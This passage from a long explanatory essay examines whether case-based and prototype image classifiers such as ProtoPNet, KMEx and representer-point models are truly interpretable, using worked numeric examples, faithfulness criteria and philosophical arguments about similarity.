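The guarantee applies to the complete list, and users rarely see it. Here is what someone would calculate from the nearest cases in the four-example vote:

| Cases shown | Probability of A among them |
|---|---|
| Nearest 1 | 1.00 |
| Nearest 2 | 0.52 |
| Nearest 3 | 0.67 |
| All 4 | 0.58 |

Every row favours A, but only the last row gives the model's probability. The shorter lists therefore have the weakness that Rudin finds in post-hoc explanations. Their advantage over those explanations is that the missing part can be shown on request.

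For ProtoPNet, the complete list is long. Each of the bird model's 2,000 prototypes, ten per species, has a weight for every species, which makes 400,000 weights. Most are close to zero after training, but small weights can add up. If the 1,990 prototypes of other species each had a score of 1 and a weight of −0.001, together they would lower a species' total by about two points. A user who asks only why one species scored higher than another could look at just the 20 prototypes of those two species, provided the remaining weights are negligible.

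In practice, displays are even shorter because developers usually show users only a few prototypes. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* therefore bases its measures of prototype quality on the five most activated prototypes per image.

Janusz and colleagues tested how much a model can depend on the remaining prototypes. One version of ProtoQuant identified 87.76% of the birds correctly with all its prototypes, but only 67.21% when they limited each species to its ten highest-weighted prototypes. At least one photograph in five must therefore have received a different label, which shows that prototypes outside a short list can decide the outcome. This is not quite a test of displays, since the ten highest-weighted prototypes for a species need not be the ten that contribute most for a particular photograph.

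After pruning the model to ten prototypes per species, they trained it further, and accuracy recovered to 86.07%. A developer can therefore make a short list of prototypes complete by building the model to use only those on the list, which here lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

### Deleting a case and retraining without it

"The model predicted A because of case 1" sounds like a claim about what the model would have predicted without case 1. A developer can remove the case in at least two ways. One is to delete it from the store and leave the encoder unchanged, as in the calculation above. Another is to remove it from the training data and retrain the whole model, which may produce a different encoder and so change every distance.

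Deleting a case from the vote and retraining without that case can give opposite labels, and the vote guarantees only the result of the deletion. In the four-example vote, deleting case 1 changes the label to B. Suppose instead that retraining without case 1 produced an encoder that put case 2 further from the input and case 3 closer, so that the squared distances for cases 2, 3 and 4 were 0.9, 0.2 and 1.0. The weights would then be 0.407, 0.819 and 0.368, the probability of A would be 0.51, and the label would still be A.

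In ProtoPNet, a developer could remove the photograph that a prototype came from, keep the encoder, and repeat the projection step with the remaining photographs. The closest remaining patch from the same species would then replace the prototype. If that patch were nearly identical to the original, the total scores would hardly change, even though deleting the prototype would remove all of its points.

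Training examples that are never displayed also influence the prediction. In ProtoPNet's bird model, at most 2,000 photographs can supply prototypes, but the training objective averages over every training photograph. The encoder also started from a network trained on ImageNet, so photographs of objects unrelated to birds helped determine which birds count as similar. A list of prototypes can therefore fully explain the vote without showing all the ways the training data influenced it.

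To avoid this kind of confusion, *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers studying language models specify the quantity they want to know and the intervention that would reveal it, since evidence about one intervention may not support a claim about another. For case-based classifiers, that means replacing "because of case 1" with a longer statement that is exactly true: "deleting case 1 from the store, with the encoder fixed, would change the label to B".

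### Which criteria of faithfulness the vote meets

Researchers have proposed many measures of faithfulness, and they can disagree about the same explanation. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, analyse eight of them and sort them into three groups:

- **Correspondence:** the numbers in the explanation should predict how the model's score changes when someone alters the input.
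- **Dependence:** the score should fall when someone removes the parts of the input that the explanation calls important.
- **Retained support:** the score should stay high when someone keeps only those parts, or should not change when someone alters the others.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that measures from different groups can rank two explanations in opposite orders. They think this happens because faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, one that requires an explanation to be accurate without specifying what the explanation claims. For example, a list of important words could mean that the prediction depends on those words, or that those words would be enough to produce it. They note that Jacovi and Goldberg themselves called the requirement "vague and incomplete" in a later paper.

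In one of their examples, a lender must give a rejected applicant the main reasons for the decision. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A common method splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short credit history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice.

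The eight measures concern parts of the input, such as words or pixels, but the same three questions can be asked about stored cases. ProtoPNet's vote then has an advantage, because each prototype adds its points to a species' total regardless of the others. Removing some prototypes lowers the total by exactly the points they contributed, which satisfies correspondence. Dependence and retained support also agree, because whichever of two lists of prototypes has more points causes the larger drop when removed and leaves the higher total when it alone is kept.

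The red-bellied woodpecker shows how a short display performs. Its total was 32.736, the three prototypes in the illustration contributed 16.929, and the red-cockaded woodpecker had 16.886. Assuming that the second species' total stays the same:

| Change to the red-bellied woodpecker's prototypes | New total | Still ahead of the red-cockaded woodpecker? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the head prototype | 25.067 | Yes |
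| Remove all three | 15.807 | No |
| Keep only those three | 16.929 | Yes, by 0.043 |

Together, the three prototypes pass both tests against this rival, though they barely pass the second. The head prototype contributed more points than any other prototype shown, but on its own it fails the dependence test if passing requires the label to change. The guarantee covers how many points each prototype contributes, but whether a particular selection of prototypes is enough to decide the label varies from photograph to photograph.

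A case's weight is exactly the amount by which its class's sum falls when the case is removed, but the probability can change by a different amount. In the four-example vote, case 1 has 32% of the total weight, but removing it lowers the probability of A by only 20 percentage points, from 0.58 to 0.38. To find the change in probability, a user has to divide the new sum for A by the new total.

All of these results concern changes to the stored cases. The original measures change the input, and the vote guarantees nothing about those changes, because altering a few pixels can change the encoder's output and therefore every similarity score at once. For some purposes, people need to know how changes to the input affect the result. US rules require lenders to describe accurately the factors they actually considered or scored. Suppose a lender used a case-based classifier and sent a rejected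 applicant the records of the past borrowers who decided the vote, along with the weight given to each. The applicant could check the sum and still not know whether to pay off a credit card or correct an error in the file.

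## What does a learned similarity leave unexplained?

The lender in the last example could tell a rejected applicant which past borrowers decided the vote and how much each one counted, but not why the model treated those borrowers as similar to the applicant. Critics of case-based classifiers object that this missing explanation matters most. They argue that people can follow the vote only because the encoder has already done the difficult computation, and that a similarity score does not show in what respect two things are alike.

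### Learning a distance means learning an encoder

Learning a distance is equivalent to learning an encoder, as Rudin and colleagues point out, even though a learned distance sounds more modest than a neural network. The two hospital patients from earlier differ by three years of age and four units of blood pressure, so their squared distance is 9 + 16 = 25. If training gives the age term four times as much weight, the squared distance becomes 4 × 9 + 16 = 52. An encoder that doubles every age and leaves blood pressure unchanged gives the same result, because the ages become 128 and 122 and the squared distance is 36 + 16 = 52.

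One method that Rudin and colleagues describe learns a matrix of such weights, M, which can also combine features. Training moves each example closer to chosen neighbours of its own class and keeps examples of other classes at least one unit away. The squared distance between examples x and y is (x − y)ᵀM(x − y). Since M can be written as LᵀL, the encoder is φ(x) = Lx, a single matrix multiplication. ProtoPNet uses a deep network instead.

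The equivalence is limited because every encoder defines a distance, but some distances do not correspond to any encoder of this kind. Suppose one point lies at distance 1 from each of three others, and those three lie at distance 2 from one another. In Euclidean space, the first point would have to be the midpoint of each pair of the others, which is impossible for three distinct points. This doesn't weaken the objection, because the case-based classifiers at issue compute their distances from embeddings.

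How much the vote contributes to the classification depends on the encoder. If the encoder left its inputs unchanged, the vote would compare raw pixels. At the other extreme, an encoder could map every input it assigns to class A to one point and every other input to a second point. The votes would then be unanimous and the arithmetic clear, but the encoder would already have determined the label. ProtoPNet's training moves its encoder some way towards that extreme by grouping patches around their own species' prototypes.

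### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972; published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, Goodman, 2020) that any two things are alike in some respect, so calling them similar is empty until someone specifies which respect counts.

Suppose a classifier matches a patch of a new photograph to a stored patch. Both patches show a red crown, barred feathers, a head turned to the left and blurred bark. The match could be based on colour, texture, pose, background or a combination of these.

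Now imagine two encoders, one that responds only to the crown's colour and one that responds only to the background. Both could place the patches at a squared distance of 0.01, which gives a ProtoPNet score of about 4.6. A developer then replaces the bark in the new photograph with open sky and leaves the bird alone:

| Encoder responds to | Score with bark | Score with sky |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the crown | 4.6 | 4.6 |
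| Background | 4.6 | 0.7 |

The last score assumes that the squared distance rises to 1. For the original photograph, both models would accurately display the same patches with the same score, so only the altered photograph shows that the scores had different causes.

Counting everything that two patches have in common does not remove the need to choose a respect in which they are similar. Quine (1969) explains why. Things can be grouped in any combination, so if every grouping counts as a shared property, all pairs are equally similar. With four patches, any two share four groups, because each of the other two patches can be included or left out. Two woodpecker heads therefore share four properties, and so do a head and a patch of sky. With n patches, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻². Someone has to decide which properties matter, and Quine concludes that defining similarity by properties selected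 in this way "is no better than accepting similarity as undefined".

An encoder does make this choice, since φ fixes an exact distance between any two patches. But users lack a description of the choice in terms they can apply. Goodman's complaint therefore concerns what the model displays more than what it computes.

A developer can see in what respect two of the hospital patients are similar by splitting the distance between them into age and blood pressure. This doesn't work for an embedding, because its numbers have no names.

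How much each number in an embedding contributes to a squared distance also depends on the choice of axes. Suppose two embeddings have two numbers each and differ by 3 in the first and 4 in the second. The squared distance is 25, and the first number accounts for 36% of it. If the developer rotates the latent space until the whole difference lies along the first axis, the differences become 5 and 0, and the first number accounts for 100% of the same squared distance. Rotating every embedding and prototype in the same way preserves every distance, and therefore every score and prediction, so the distances alone cannot show which breakdown is correct. In the patient example, there is a good reason to prefer the original axes, because people measure age and blood pressure.

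A distance can also omit a respect that matters. Dodge (2022), in *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, points out that nearest neighbours can change when a feature is missing. Suppose the hospital has a second stored patient, who differs from the new one by 6 years and 8 units of pressure, and suppose it adds a measure of kidney function:

| Stored patient | Distance without kidney function | Difference in kidney function | Distance with it |
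|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Second | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The nearest neighbour changes from the first patient to the second. A doctor who reads the list "age, blood pressure" may notice that kidney function is missing, but nobody can tell from reading 128 unnamed numbers that they omit the colour of the crown.

Dodge adds that the same distance can mean different things in different places. Moving an input by one unit may change its label near the boundary between two classes but may never do so far from it. He still accepts that explanation by similar cases is sound for nearest-neighbour models, meaning that it tells "nothing but the truth" about them, but he objects that distance is only weakly connected to what people mean by similarity.

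### Can people check the features by eye?

Rudin and colleagues answer by treating image classification as two steps. They argue that people don't need to follow how the encoder works if they can "visually verify" that it has extracted a recognisable feature.

People rely on instruments in much the same way. A nurse can use a thermometer without understanding its electronics, because she can compare it with another thermometer. But she knows what it should measure, whereas ProtoPNet's training labels name only the species. A person who looks at a prototype therefore has to supply a description, such as "woodpecker's head", before she can check whether that description is right.

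She can confirm by looking at the two patches that both show a head, but not that this is why the score is high. Suppose that every training photograph of the species shows the bird against bark. A prototype that responds to heads and one that responds to the surrounding bark could then select exactly the same patches, so looking at all of them would not tell her which one the model had learned. She would need photographs of heads against the sky and of bark without birds. A head prototype should score high on the former and low on the latter, and a bark prototype should do the reverse.

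She would also need to see heads that failed to match. Even if the ten highest-scoring patches all show heads, "head" looks like a much worse description if the prototype gives low scores to 60 of the next 100 heads of the same species. Perhaps it responds only to heads in bright sunlight, and the top ten all happened to be sunlit.

Inspecting a classifier's prototypes is a better way to find faults than to rule them out. Rudin and colleagues imagine a breast-cancer classifier with a prototype that shows text on a mammogram, such as a doctor's notes or a patient's ID. A doctor would recognise the problem immediately and could ask the developer to replace the prototype. But if a prototype showed ordinary-looking tissue and the match depended on faint noise from one scanner, she would see nothing wrong. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) similarly warn in *This Looks Like That... Does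 it?* that flaws are easy to notice in pictures of birds and harder to notice in medical images.

Rudin and colleagues themselves set a higher standard when they compare an interpretable model to an estate agent who explains how a house's roof and backyard compare with those of similar properties. ProtoPNet in effect shows the other roof and scores the match, but it doesn't explain whether the roofs match in age, material or condition. Rudin and colleagues are suitably careful in the caption to one of their own ProtoPNet examples, where they write that a bird counts as a clay-coloured sparrow because "(the network thinks that)" its head looks like a typical head of that species.

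The two-step defence can succeed for a particular prototype if someone describes the feature and tests the description on well-chosen photographs. The defence therefore applies only to individual prototypes in a trained model, and the architecture can't guarantee in advance that it will succeed.

### Human experts cannot fully explain likeness either

Another defence appeals to the way people reason. In *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, Keane and Kenny (2019) report a common claim that reasoning from examples has a "natural" transparency because human experts sometimes reason that way, but note that researchers have not always tested this claim extensively with users. Rudin and colleagues likewise compare their models to an ornithologist who matches a bird's features with those of known species.

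If someone asks the ornithologist why two heads look alike, she can answer that both have red crowns. If they then ask why the two reds look alike, she soon runs out of answers, and Quine's argument suggests that a definition of similarity would not help her. It would be unfair to require an encoder to provide an explanation that no expert could give.

This defence is right that every explanation stops somewhere, but it matters where. "Both crowns are red" stops at something the listener can see. He can check it in both photographs, predict that a bird with a brown crown would match less well, and object that several species of woodpecker have red crowns. He can't do any of this with a similarity score of 4.6.

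An experienced radiologist may feel that a scan resembles one she saw years ago without being able to name a single feature they share. A hospital may reasonably rely on her judgement if she has usually been right, but few people would say that she had explained her diagnosis. Accurate predictions on new photographs can justify the same kind of trust in an encoder, but they do not make its similarities understandable.

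Developers have an advantage over the hospital because they can alter a photograph thousands of times and record the similarity score after each change. No radiologist would agree to that many tests. If the results showed that the score depended almost entirely on the crown's colour, users would have an explanation much like the ornithologist's. But that explanation would come from the experiments, not from the two patches that the model displays.

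We also have less reason to assume that an encoder's standard of similarity matches ours. People mostly agree about which patches are red, so one person's sense of similarity is a fair guide to another's. An encoder trained only to separate labels might use a different standard and still classify birds correctly.

Whether users need a shared stopping point depends on what they want to do. A user can take the scores as given to check the vote, and can count the model's errors to find out how often it is right. But to dispute a match or predict how the model will treat a new photograph, she needs to know what counts as similar in terms she can apply herself.

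### Linear models with unreadable features

Defenders can also argue that the objection proves too much. Linear models are a standard example of interpretable models. Consider one that computes

total = 2.1 × z₁₇ − 0.8 × z₅₂

where z₁₇ and z₅₂ are two numbers from the middle of a neural network. Anyone can do the arithmetic, but nobody knows what the numbers mean. If unreadable inputs disqualify a case-based classifier, they must disqualify this linear model too.

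The critics' objection also applies to this model, but that would refute the objection only if the model were clearly interpretable. The model fails Lipton's test for decomposability because its features are anonymous. The objection therefore extends to any model that applies simple arithmetic to unreadable features.

In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) extend it in the same way. They consider it "overly simplistic" to call nearest-neighbour models self-interpretable, because interpretability depends on whether people can understand the stored examples and their features. They see similar problems with decision trees. A branch that reads "z₁₇ is greater than 0.4" is no clearer than the linear formula.

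They also show that neighbours can fail to explain in what respect two cases are similar even when there is no encoder. In their example, a model compares black-and-white images of handwritten digits pixel by pixel and copies the label of the single nearest one. It correctly labels a 4 because the nearest stored image is also a 4. Someone who sees that neighbour still can't tell which of the 784 pixels mattered. A separate calculation finds the smallest change that would turn the label into a 9. That change involves 13 pixels, which correspond to key differences in the shape of the digit.

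Barceló and colleagues prove that, for features that are either on or off, deciding whether such a change exists within a given number of features is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. In practice, they could compute explanations in under two minutes for datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of examples. But the explanations were useful because the features were pixels, which people can look at. The same calculation on an embedding might return "change numbers 17 and 52", which would mean little to a person.

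A case-based classifier attaches a picture to each score, but the picture identifies only the point in the latent space where the score is highest. It does not show which changes to a patch would lower the score and which would leave it unchanged. A user needs to know both to understand what the prototype represents.

### Explaining why a case was retrieved

Researchers raised this problem long before ProtoPNet. Case-based reasoning is an older branch of artificial intelligence in which a system solves a new problem by retrieving similar past cases and adapting their solutions. These systems usually explained a solution by showing the user the retrieved case. Sørmo and Cassens (2004), in *Explanation Goals in Case-Based Reasoning*, argued that a good explanation depends on the user's goals, and used those goals to identify limitations in showing the case alone.

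Keane and Kenny describe a distinction from the same literature between transparency, or how a system reached its answer, and justification, or why the answer is good. A case-based classifier's vote makes the last step transparent, but the cases justify the label only if they are similar in a way that is relevant to it. Two birds with the same head markings usually belong to the same species, but two birds photographed against the same kind of bark may not. If the match rested on the bark, the neighbours would give no good reason to believe the label, even if it were correct.

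Dodge goes further, arguing that similar cases describe a decision without justifying it. Leake (2022) replies in *Case-Based Explanation* that they can provide assurance if similar problems have similar solutions. He discusses a study in which people read that an applicant was refused cheaper car insurance, with the explanation that a similar customer, Claire, who was 38 and drove 850 miles a month, had an accident the following year. Leake considers scepticism reasonable here, because accidents depend partly on chance and similar drivers can have different records. He expects the method to suit house prices better.

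Leake also replies that similarity "may itself be explained", and he classifies explanations by whether the cases are connected to the system's reasoning and whether the system explains why they are relevant. A case-based classifier automatically meets the first condition, since the distances that select the cases also determine the vote, but it does not meet the second if its encoder is unreadable. Leake thinks the first condition is enough when the aim is to establish trust in a system, which favours the advocates. But he adds that explanations may work well only if they also help users understand the similarity.

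One system from this tradition, LID, satisfies both conditions. In *The Explanatory Power of Symbolic Similarity in Case-Based Reasoning* (Plaza, Armengol and Ontañón, 2005), it classifies a new case as follows:

1. Start with an empty description, which fits every stored case.
2. Add the feature of the new case that best separates the classes, and drop the stored cases that do not share it.
3. Repeat until all the remaining cases belong to one class or no feature can separate them further.
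4. Predict the class of the remaining cases, or the most common class if they disagree.

Suppose a new bird has a red crown, a barred back and a short tail. Four stored birds have red crowns, and three of them belong to the same species. If adding "barred back" leaves only those three, LID stops and returns the species, the three birds and the description "red crown, barred back". In an example with marine sponges, the description includes the shape of the large needles in the skeleton and the absence of gemmules (small reproductive buds).

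The description is faithful, as a vote is, because LID used it to select the cases. A biologist can check whether the new sponge has no gemmules and can argue that the feature is irrelevant. Plaza and colleagues note that showing only the retrieved case may not be enough when cases have a complex structure, because users can't easily see which aspects the system treated as relevant. They also cite proposals to show how much each feature contributed, or which features distinguish the competing cases.

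Roth-Berghofer and Bahls (2008) describe myCBR, an open-source tool with two kinds of built-in explanation. "Backward explanations" show why a search returned its results, and "forward explanations" help developers design the similarity measure.

These systems show that the demand to explain similarity is old and can be met. But LID can name the shared features only because people had already described every sponge in those terms. Neural encoders became popular for images largely because they don't need such descriptions, and a developer who uses one loses the vocabulary that LID's explanations depend on.

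### What argument can settle and what needs experiments

No experiment is needed to show that a perfect similarity score does not guarantee a visible likeness. One cell of ProtoPNet's 7-by-7 grid corresponds roughly to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 colour values at three per pixel. If each value has 256 possible levels, there are 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ ways to fill the square. If the embedding has 128 numbers, stored in 32 bits each, it can take at most 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ forms. With the rest of the photograph held fixed, each embedding that occurs is therefore shared by at least 2²⁰⁴⁸⁰ different squares on average.

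These squares can't all look alike. Even if people could not notice a change of ten levels up or down in any of the values, only about 2¹³⁵⁰⁰ squares would look the same as a given one. Some visibly different squares must therefore receive exactly the same score. Most of them would probably look like random noise, not like part of a bird photograph, so the calculation doesn't show how often this happens with real pictures.

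Hoffmann and colleagues state that, for people to read ProtoPNet's matches correctly, ProtoPNet must rate two patches as similar if and only if they look similar to a person. They derive this condition from a definition of interpretability that requires descriptions to use terms meaningful to the user and to match the model's actual reasoning.

They then tested both directions on photographs of birds. In one experiment, they added noise that people could not see, which made a prototype of a head match a bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head. The model still predicted the correct species. In the other, they compressed the training photographs of half the species. For those species, similarity scores were much lower for uncompressed test photographs than for compressed ones, although the two versions look almost the same to people.

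The stomach experiment required deliberate tampering, so it shows that such a failure is possible but not that it is common. The compression result is more worrying in practice, because training photographs often come from different sources. Hoffmann and colleagues still think prototype models usually produce understandable decisions, and they present their results as a call for caution. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) are more critical, concluding in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* that such models are "currently not inherently self-explainable".

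A developer can find out whether the woodpecker's score of 6.499 came from the bark or the red crown only by changing each separately and measuring the effect on the score. The answer may differ for the next prototype, and it may change if she retrains the encoder.

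## Can an ordinary black box be rewritten as a vote among cases?

A vote is equally easy to follow with any encoder, even one that has already made the decision. Suppose a hospital has a black-box network that takes a scan and returns the probability that a lump is malignant. A developer builds a case-based classifier that uses this probability as the entire embedding, so φ(x) is a single number between 0 and 1. The classifier stores four past scans, finds the two closest to a new scan and returns their label.

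### A vote on the black box's own output

The black box returns 0.93 for a new scan, which gives these distances:

| Stored scan | Embedding | Distance from the new scan | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.02 | Malignant |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.02 | Malignant |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.81 | Benign |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.85 | Benign |

The two nearest scans are malignant, so the classifier predicts "malignant". A doctor can check every distance and count the votes. But the black box had already classified the new scan as malignant, using a threshold of 0.5. The two neighbours count as similar only because the black box gave them similar probabilities, and the lumps may differ in shape, size and position. Saying that the new scan resembles two malignant cases therefore means little more than that the black box gave it a high probability.

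The vote is certain to agree with the black box if two conditions hold:

- The nearest cases lie on the same side of the threshold as the new scan.
- Each of those cases carries the label that the black box would give it.

If the new scan is further from the threshold than from any of its nearest cases, those cases must lie on the same side of it as the scan. Here the scan is 0.43 from the threshold and 0.02 from its neighbours. Close to the threshold, the vote can differ from the black box's output. If a scan at 0.52 has its nearest neighbours at 0.47 and 0.45, both benign, the vote returns "benign" and the black box returns "malignant".

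The labels can also make the vote disagree with the black box far from the threshold. If biopsies had shown that the lumps at 0.95 and 0.91 were benign, the vote would return "benign" for the new scan. A developer who wanted to copy the black box could prevent this by using its predictions as the stored labels instead of the biopsy results.

This classifier satisfies the third step of the advocates' argument, because it shows the comparisons it uses and approximates nothing. Yet its diagnosis is no easier to understand than the black box's. Voting among cases is therefore not enough to make a model inherently interpretable.

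### Replacing the last layer of a trained network

Nobody would deploy a classifier like this one, but researchers have converted real networks in a similar way. Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2024), in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, describe a method called KMEx that turns a trained image network into a prototype classifier in two steps:

1. Run the training images of each class through the existing encoder and group their embeddings with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The centre of each cluster becomes a prototype.
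2. Remove the network's last layer and give each new image the label of the nearest prototype.

With one prototype per class, KMEx would turn the four scans into a malignant prototype at 0.93 and a benign one at 0.10. The halfway point between them is 0.515, so the new classifier would disagree with the black box only on scans with values between 0.5 and 0.515.

Real embeddings contain many more numbers, 512 in the network that Gautam and colleagues used. They tested KMEx on seven datasets, usually with five prototypes per class, and compared it with other prototype models, including a version of ProtoPNet that compares whole images. Five of the datasets gave these results:

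| Dataset | Ordinary network | KMEx | ProtoPNet | ProtoPNet prototypes that are never the nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 61.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 92.6% | 92.4% | 94.4% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 85.6% | 85.3% | 84.9% | 16.5% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 91.8% | 91.9% | 88.1% | 22.1% |
| CelebA (faces, two classes) | 98.5% | 98.3% | 98.1% | 69.5% |

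KMEx's accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the original network's on all seven datasets, but the two models can still label individual images differently. On CIFAR-10, they could disagree on anywhere from 0.3% to 29.1% of the images at these accuracies, depending on how much their errors overlap. The true figure is probably near the lower end because the models share an encoder, but confirming this would require counting the disagreements directly.

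The last column shows how many of ProtoPNet's prototypes were never the closest to any training image. Gautam and colleagues call this "ghosting" and argue that it undermines transparency because users see unnecessary prototypes. KMEx had none, so by this measure the converted black box is more transparent than a model designed to be interpretable. But the measure suits KMEx better than ProtoPNet, because KMEx uses only the nearest prototype. ProtoPNet adds up the weighted scores of all its prototypes, so one that is never the nearest can still contribute to the total.

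Gautam and colleagues also compared maps of the pixels that mattered most to each model. On CIFAR-10, the divergence from the original network's maps was 0.117 for KMEx and 0.896 for ProtoPNet, where 0 means identical maps. They expected KMEx's maps to stay close to the original's because most of the calculation happens in the encoder, which KMEx leaves unchanged. Because the encoder is unchanged, the conversion can't explain why it places two images close together.

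The display is also less direct than ProtoPNet's. A cluster centre is an average of embeddings and may not match any image, so KMEx shows the training image closest to it. ProtoPNet avoids this substitution by moving each prototype to the embedding of a real patch.

Gautam and colleagues call the converted model "inherently interpretable" because of its prototypes and its transparent classifier. They add that interpretability still depends on people examining the prototypes and their similarity to the data. Without the requirement that people examine these, the vote on malignancy probabilities would also count as inherently interpretable.

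### Rewriting a network without changing its output

KMEx replaces part of the network's calculation. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, show that the original calculation can sometimes be written as a weighted sum over training examples. Their theorem requires that:

- The network's last layer multiplies the embedding by a matrix of weights to get a score for each class.
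- The training objective includes a penalty, λ times the sum of the squares of those weights, with λ greater than zero.
- Training has reached a stationary point, where a tiny change to the weights would neither raise nor lower the objective to a first approximation.

At a stationary point, the penalty's pull on the last-layer weights exactly balances the pull of the training examples. Each class's weights are therefore a sum of the training embeddings, with example i multiplied by a number αᵢ. The score for a new input x is then

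score(x) = α₁ φ(x₁)·φ(x) + α₂ φ(x₂)·φ(x) + … + αₙ φ(xₙ)·φ(x)

The dot means multiplying two embeddings number by number and adding the results. The size of αᵢ depends on how much the error on training example i would change if that example's score changed. A positive product counts in favour of the class and a negative one against it.

Here is a small example with a new input whose embedding is (2, 1):

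| Training example | Embedding | α | Dot product with the new input | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | −0.25 | 4 | −1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The contributions add up to 1.5. Adding the three embeddings, each multiplied by its α, gives the last-layer weights (0.75, 0), and the network computes 0.75 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 1.5. The two calculations always give the same answer, but the network stores only the two weights and makes predictions without the examples.

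If a network is already trained, Yeh and colleagues refit its last layer to reproduce the original outputs and satisfy the theorem's conditions. On CIFAR-10, refitting took less than a minute, and the correlation between the sums and the outputs was almost 1.

The sums can help developers find problems with training labels. Yeh and colleagues studied a network that misclassified 15 of 181 test photographs of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that counted most strongly against "antelope". These images contained antelopes but had labels such as "zebra" or "elephant", because other animals appeared in them too. This suggested cleaning the data or allowing several labels per image.

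But the theorem also strengthens the objection to the voting form. Many developers already use such a penalty to prevent overfitting, so an ordinary network can nearly meet the conditions even if nobody tried to make it interpretable. If an exact sum over cases were enough, that network would already be inherently interpretable, even though the similarity in the sum is a product of two unreadable embeddings. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, also notes that the method depends only on the final layer's representation.

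Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, makes a similar claim about the whole network. A kernel machine compares an input with each training example using a similarity function K, called the kernel, and computes

y = a₁ K(x, x₁) + a₂ K(x, x₂) + … + aₙ K(x, xₙ) + b

Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on the training examples. An adjustment made for one example also changes the output for other inputs, and it changes them most when their outputs depend on the weights in a similar way. Domingos adds up this effect over the whole of training:

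K(x, x′) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(x′) dt

Here ∇y(x) lists how much the output for x would change if each weight changed slightly.

A model with one weight, y = w × x, shows how a prediction can be rewritten as a sum of contributions from training examples. The weight starts at 0, and there are two training examples, an input of 1 with a target of 2 and an input of 3 with a target of 3. With half the squared error as the loss, one training step of size 0.1 raises w to 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 3 × 3) = 1.1, so the output for a new input of 2 is 2.2. The similarity between two inputs is the product of their gradients. In this model the gradient ∇y(x) is x, so the new input's similarity is 2 to the first example and 6 to the second. Multiplying each similarity by the step size and the example's initial error gives contributions of 0.4 and 1.8, which add up to 2.2. In a deep network the gradients change during training,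 so the similarities have to be recalculated at every step.

Domingos argues that this "greatly ameliorates" deep networks' lack of interpretability, because it identifies the exact space in which to compare an input with the training examples. Critics raise three problems.

**The weights depend on the input.** In an ordinary kernel machine, a₁ to aₙ and b are fixed. In Domingos's theorem they change with x, as he acknowledges. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, call this dependence "difficult to interpret". It also means that the form of the equation reveals very little by itself, because any model f can be written as a sum over cases. For any kernel that is never zero, setting aᵢ = f(x) / (n × K(x, xᵢ)) and b = 0 makes the sum equal f(x). Domingos's weights are more informative than these, but only because each one averages how sensitive the training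 loss was to an example's output.

**Real training takes finite steps, but the theorem assumes infinitely small ones.** Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, find that the step sizes used in practice introduce significant error, and they derive an exact version for finite steps. For classifiers trained with the standard cross-entropy loss, this version also has fixed weights, provided the untrained network gives the same output for every input. This solves the first two problems for those classifiers, but the calculation needs the network's weights from every training step. With 1,000 steps and 50,000 training examples, explaining one prediction would involve 50 million comparisons, each across all the network's weights.

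*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the theorem to training on random batches, including the widely used Adam method. Its formula describes the average output over the random choice of batches, so it may not match the output of the particular network a hospital has trained. Its assumptions also exclude networks with ReLU, a very common component.

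**The kernel may be hard to interpret.** Courtois and colleagues trained a small network on sequences of 64 positions, two of them marked, to decide whether the central position lay between the marks. It classified all 2,016 possible sequences correctly. The sequences with the highest kernel similarity shared exactly one mark, but such sequences can have different labels. For example, a sequence marked at 10 and 50 shares a mark with one marked at 10 and 20, but only the first has the central position, 32, between its marks. The researchers found it very hard to tell from the kernel how the network separated the classes. The kernel was more informative in their two-dimensional examples, but they doubt it will also be useful for photographs.

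### Built-in and added explanations

In what Keane and Kenny call a twin system, a neural network makes the predictions and a separate nearest-neighbour model explains them using the same dataset. In their example, the network predicts a house's price from features such as size and location. The developer extracts the weights that the network appears to give those features and uses them to find similar houses, whose prices serve as the explanation.

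One early way to extract a weight was to set a feature to zero and measure how much the network's prediction changed, on average, across the training set. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, recommend a method that uses the network's hidden units instead. It multiplies each unit's activation by the weight connecting it to the predicted class. Suppose there are two units, with connection weights of 3 and 0.1:

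| | Activations | Distance from the new input | Contributions | Distance from the new input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 2, 5 | – | 6, 0.5 | – |
| Case A | 2, 0 | 5 | 6, 0 | 0.5 |
| Case B | 0, 5 | 2 | 0, 0.5 | 6 |

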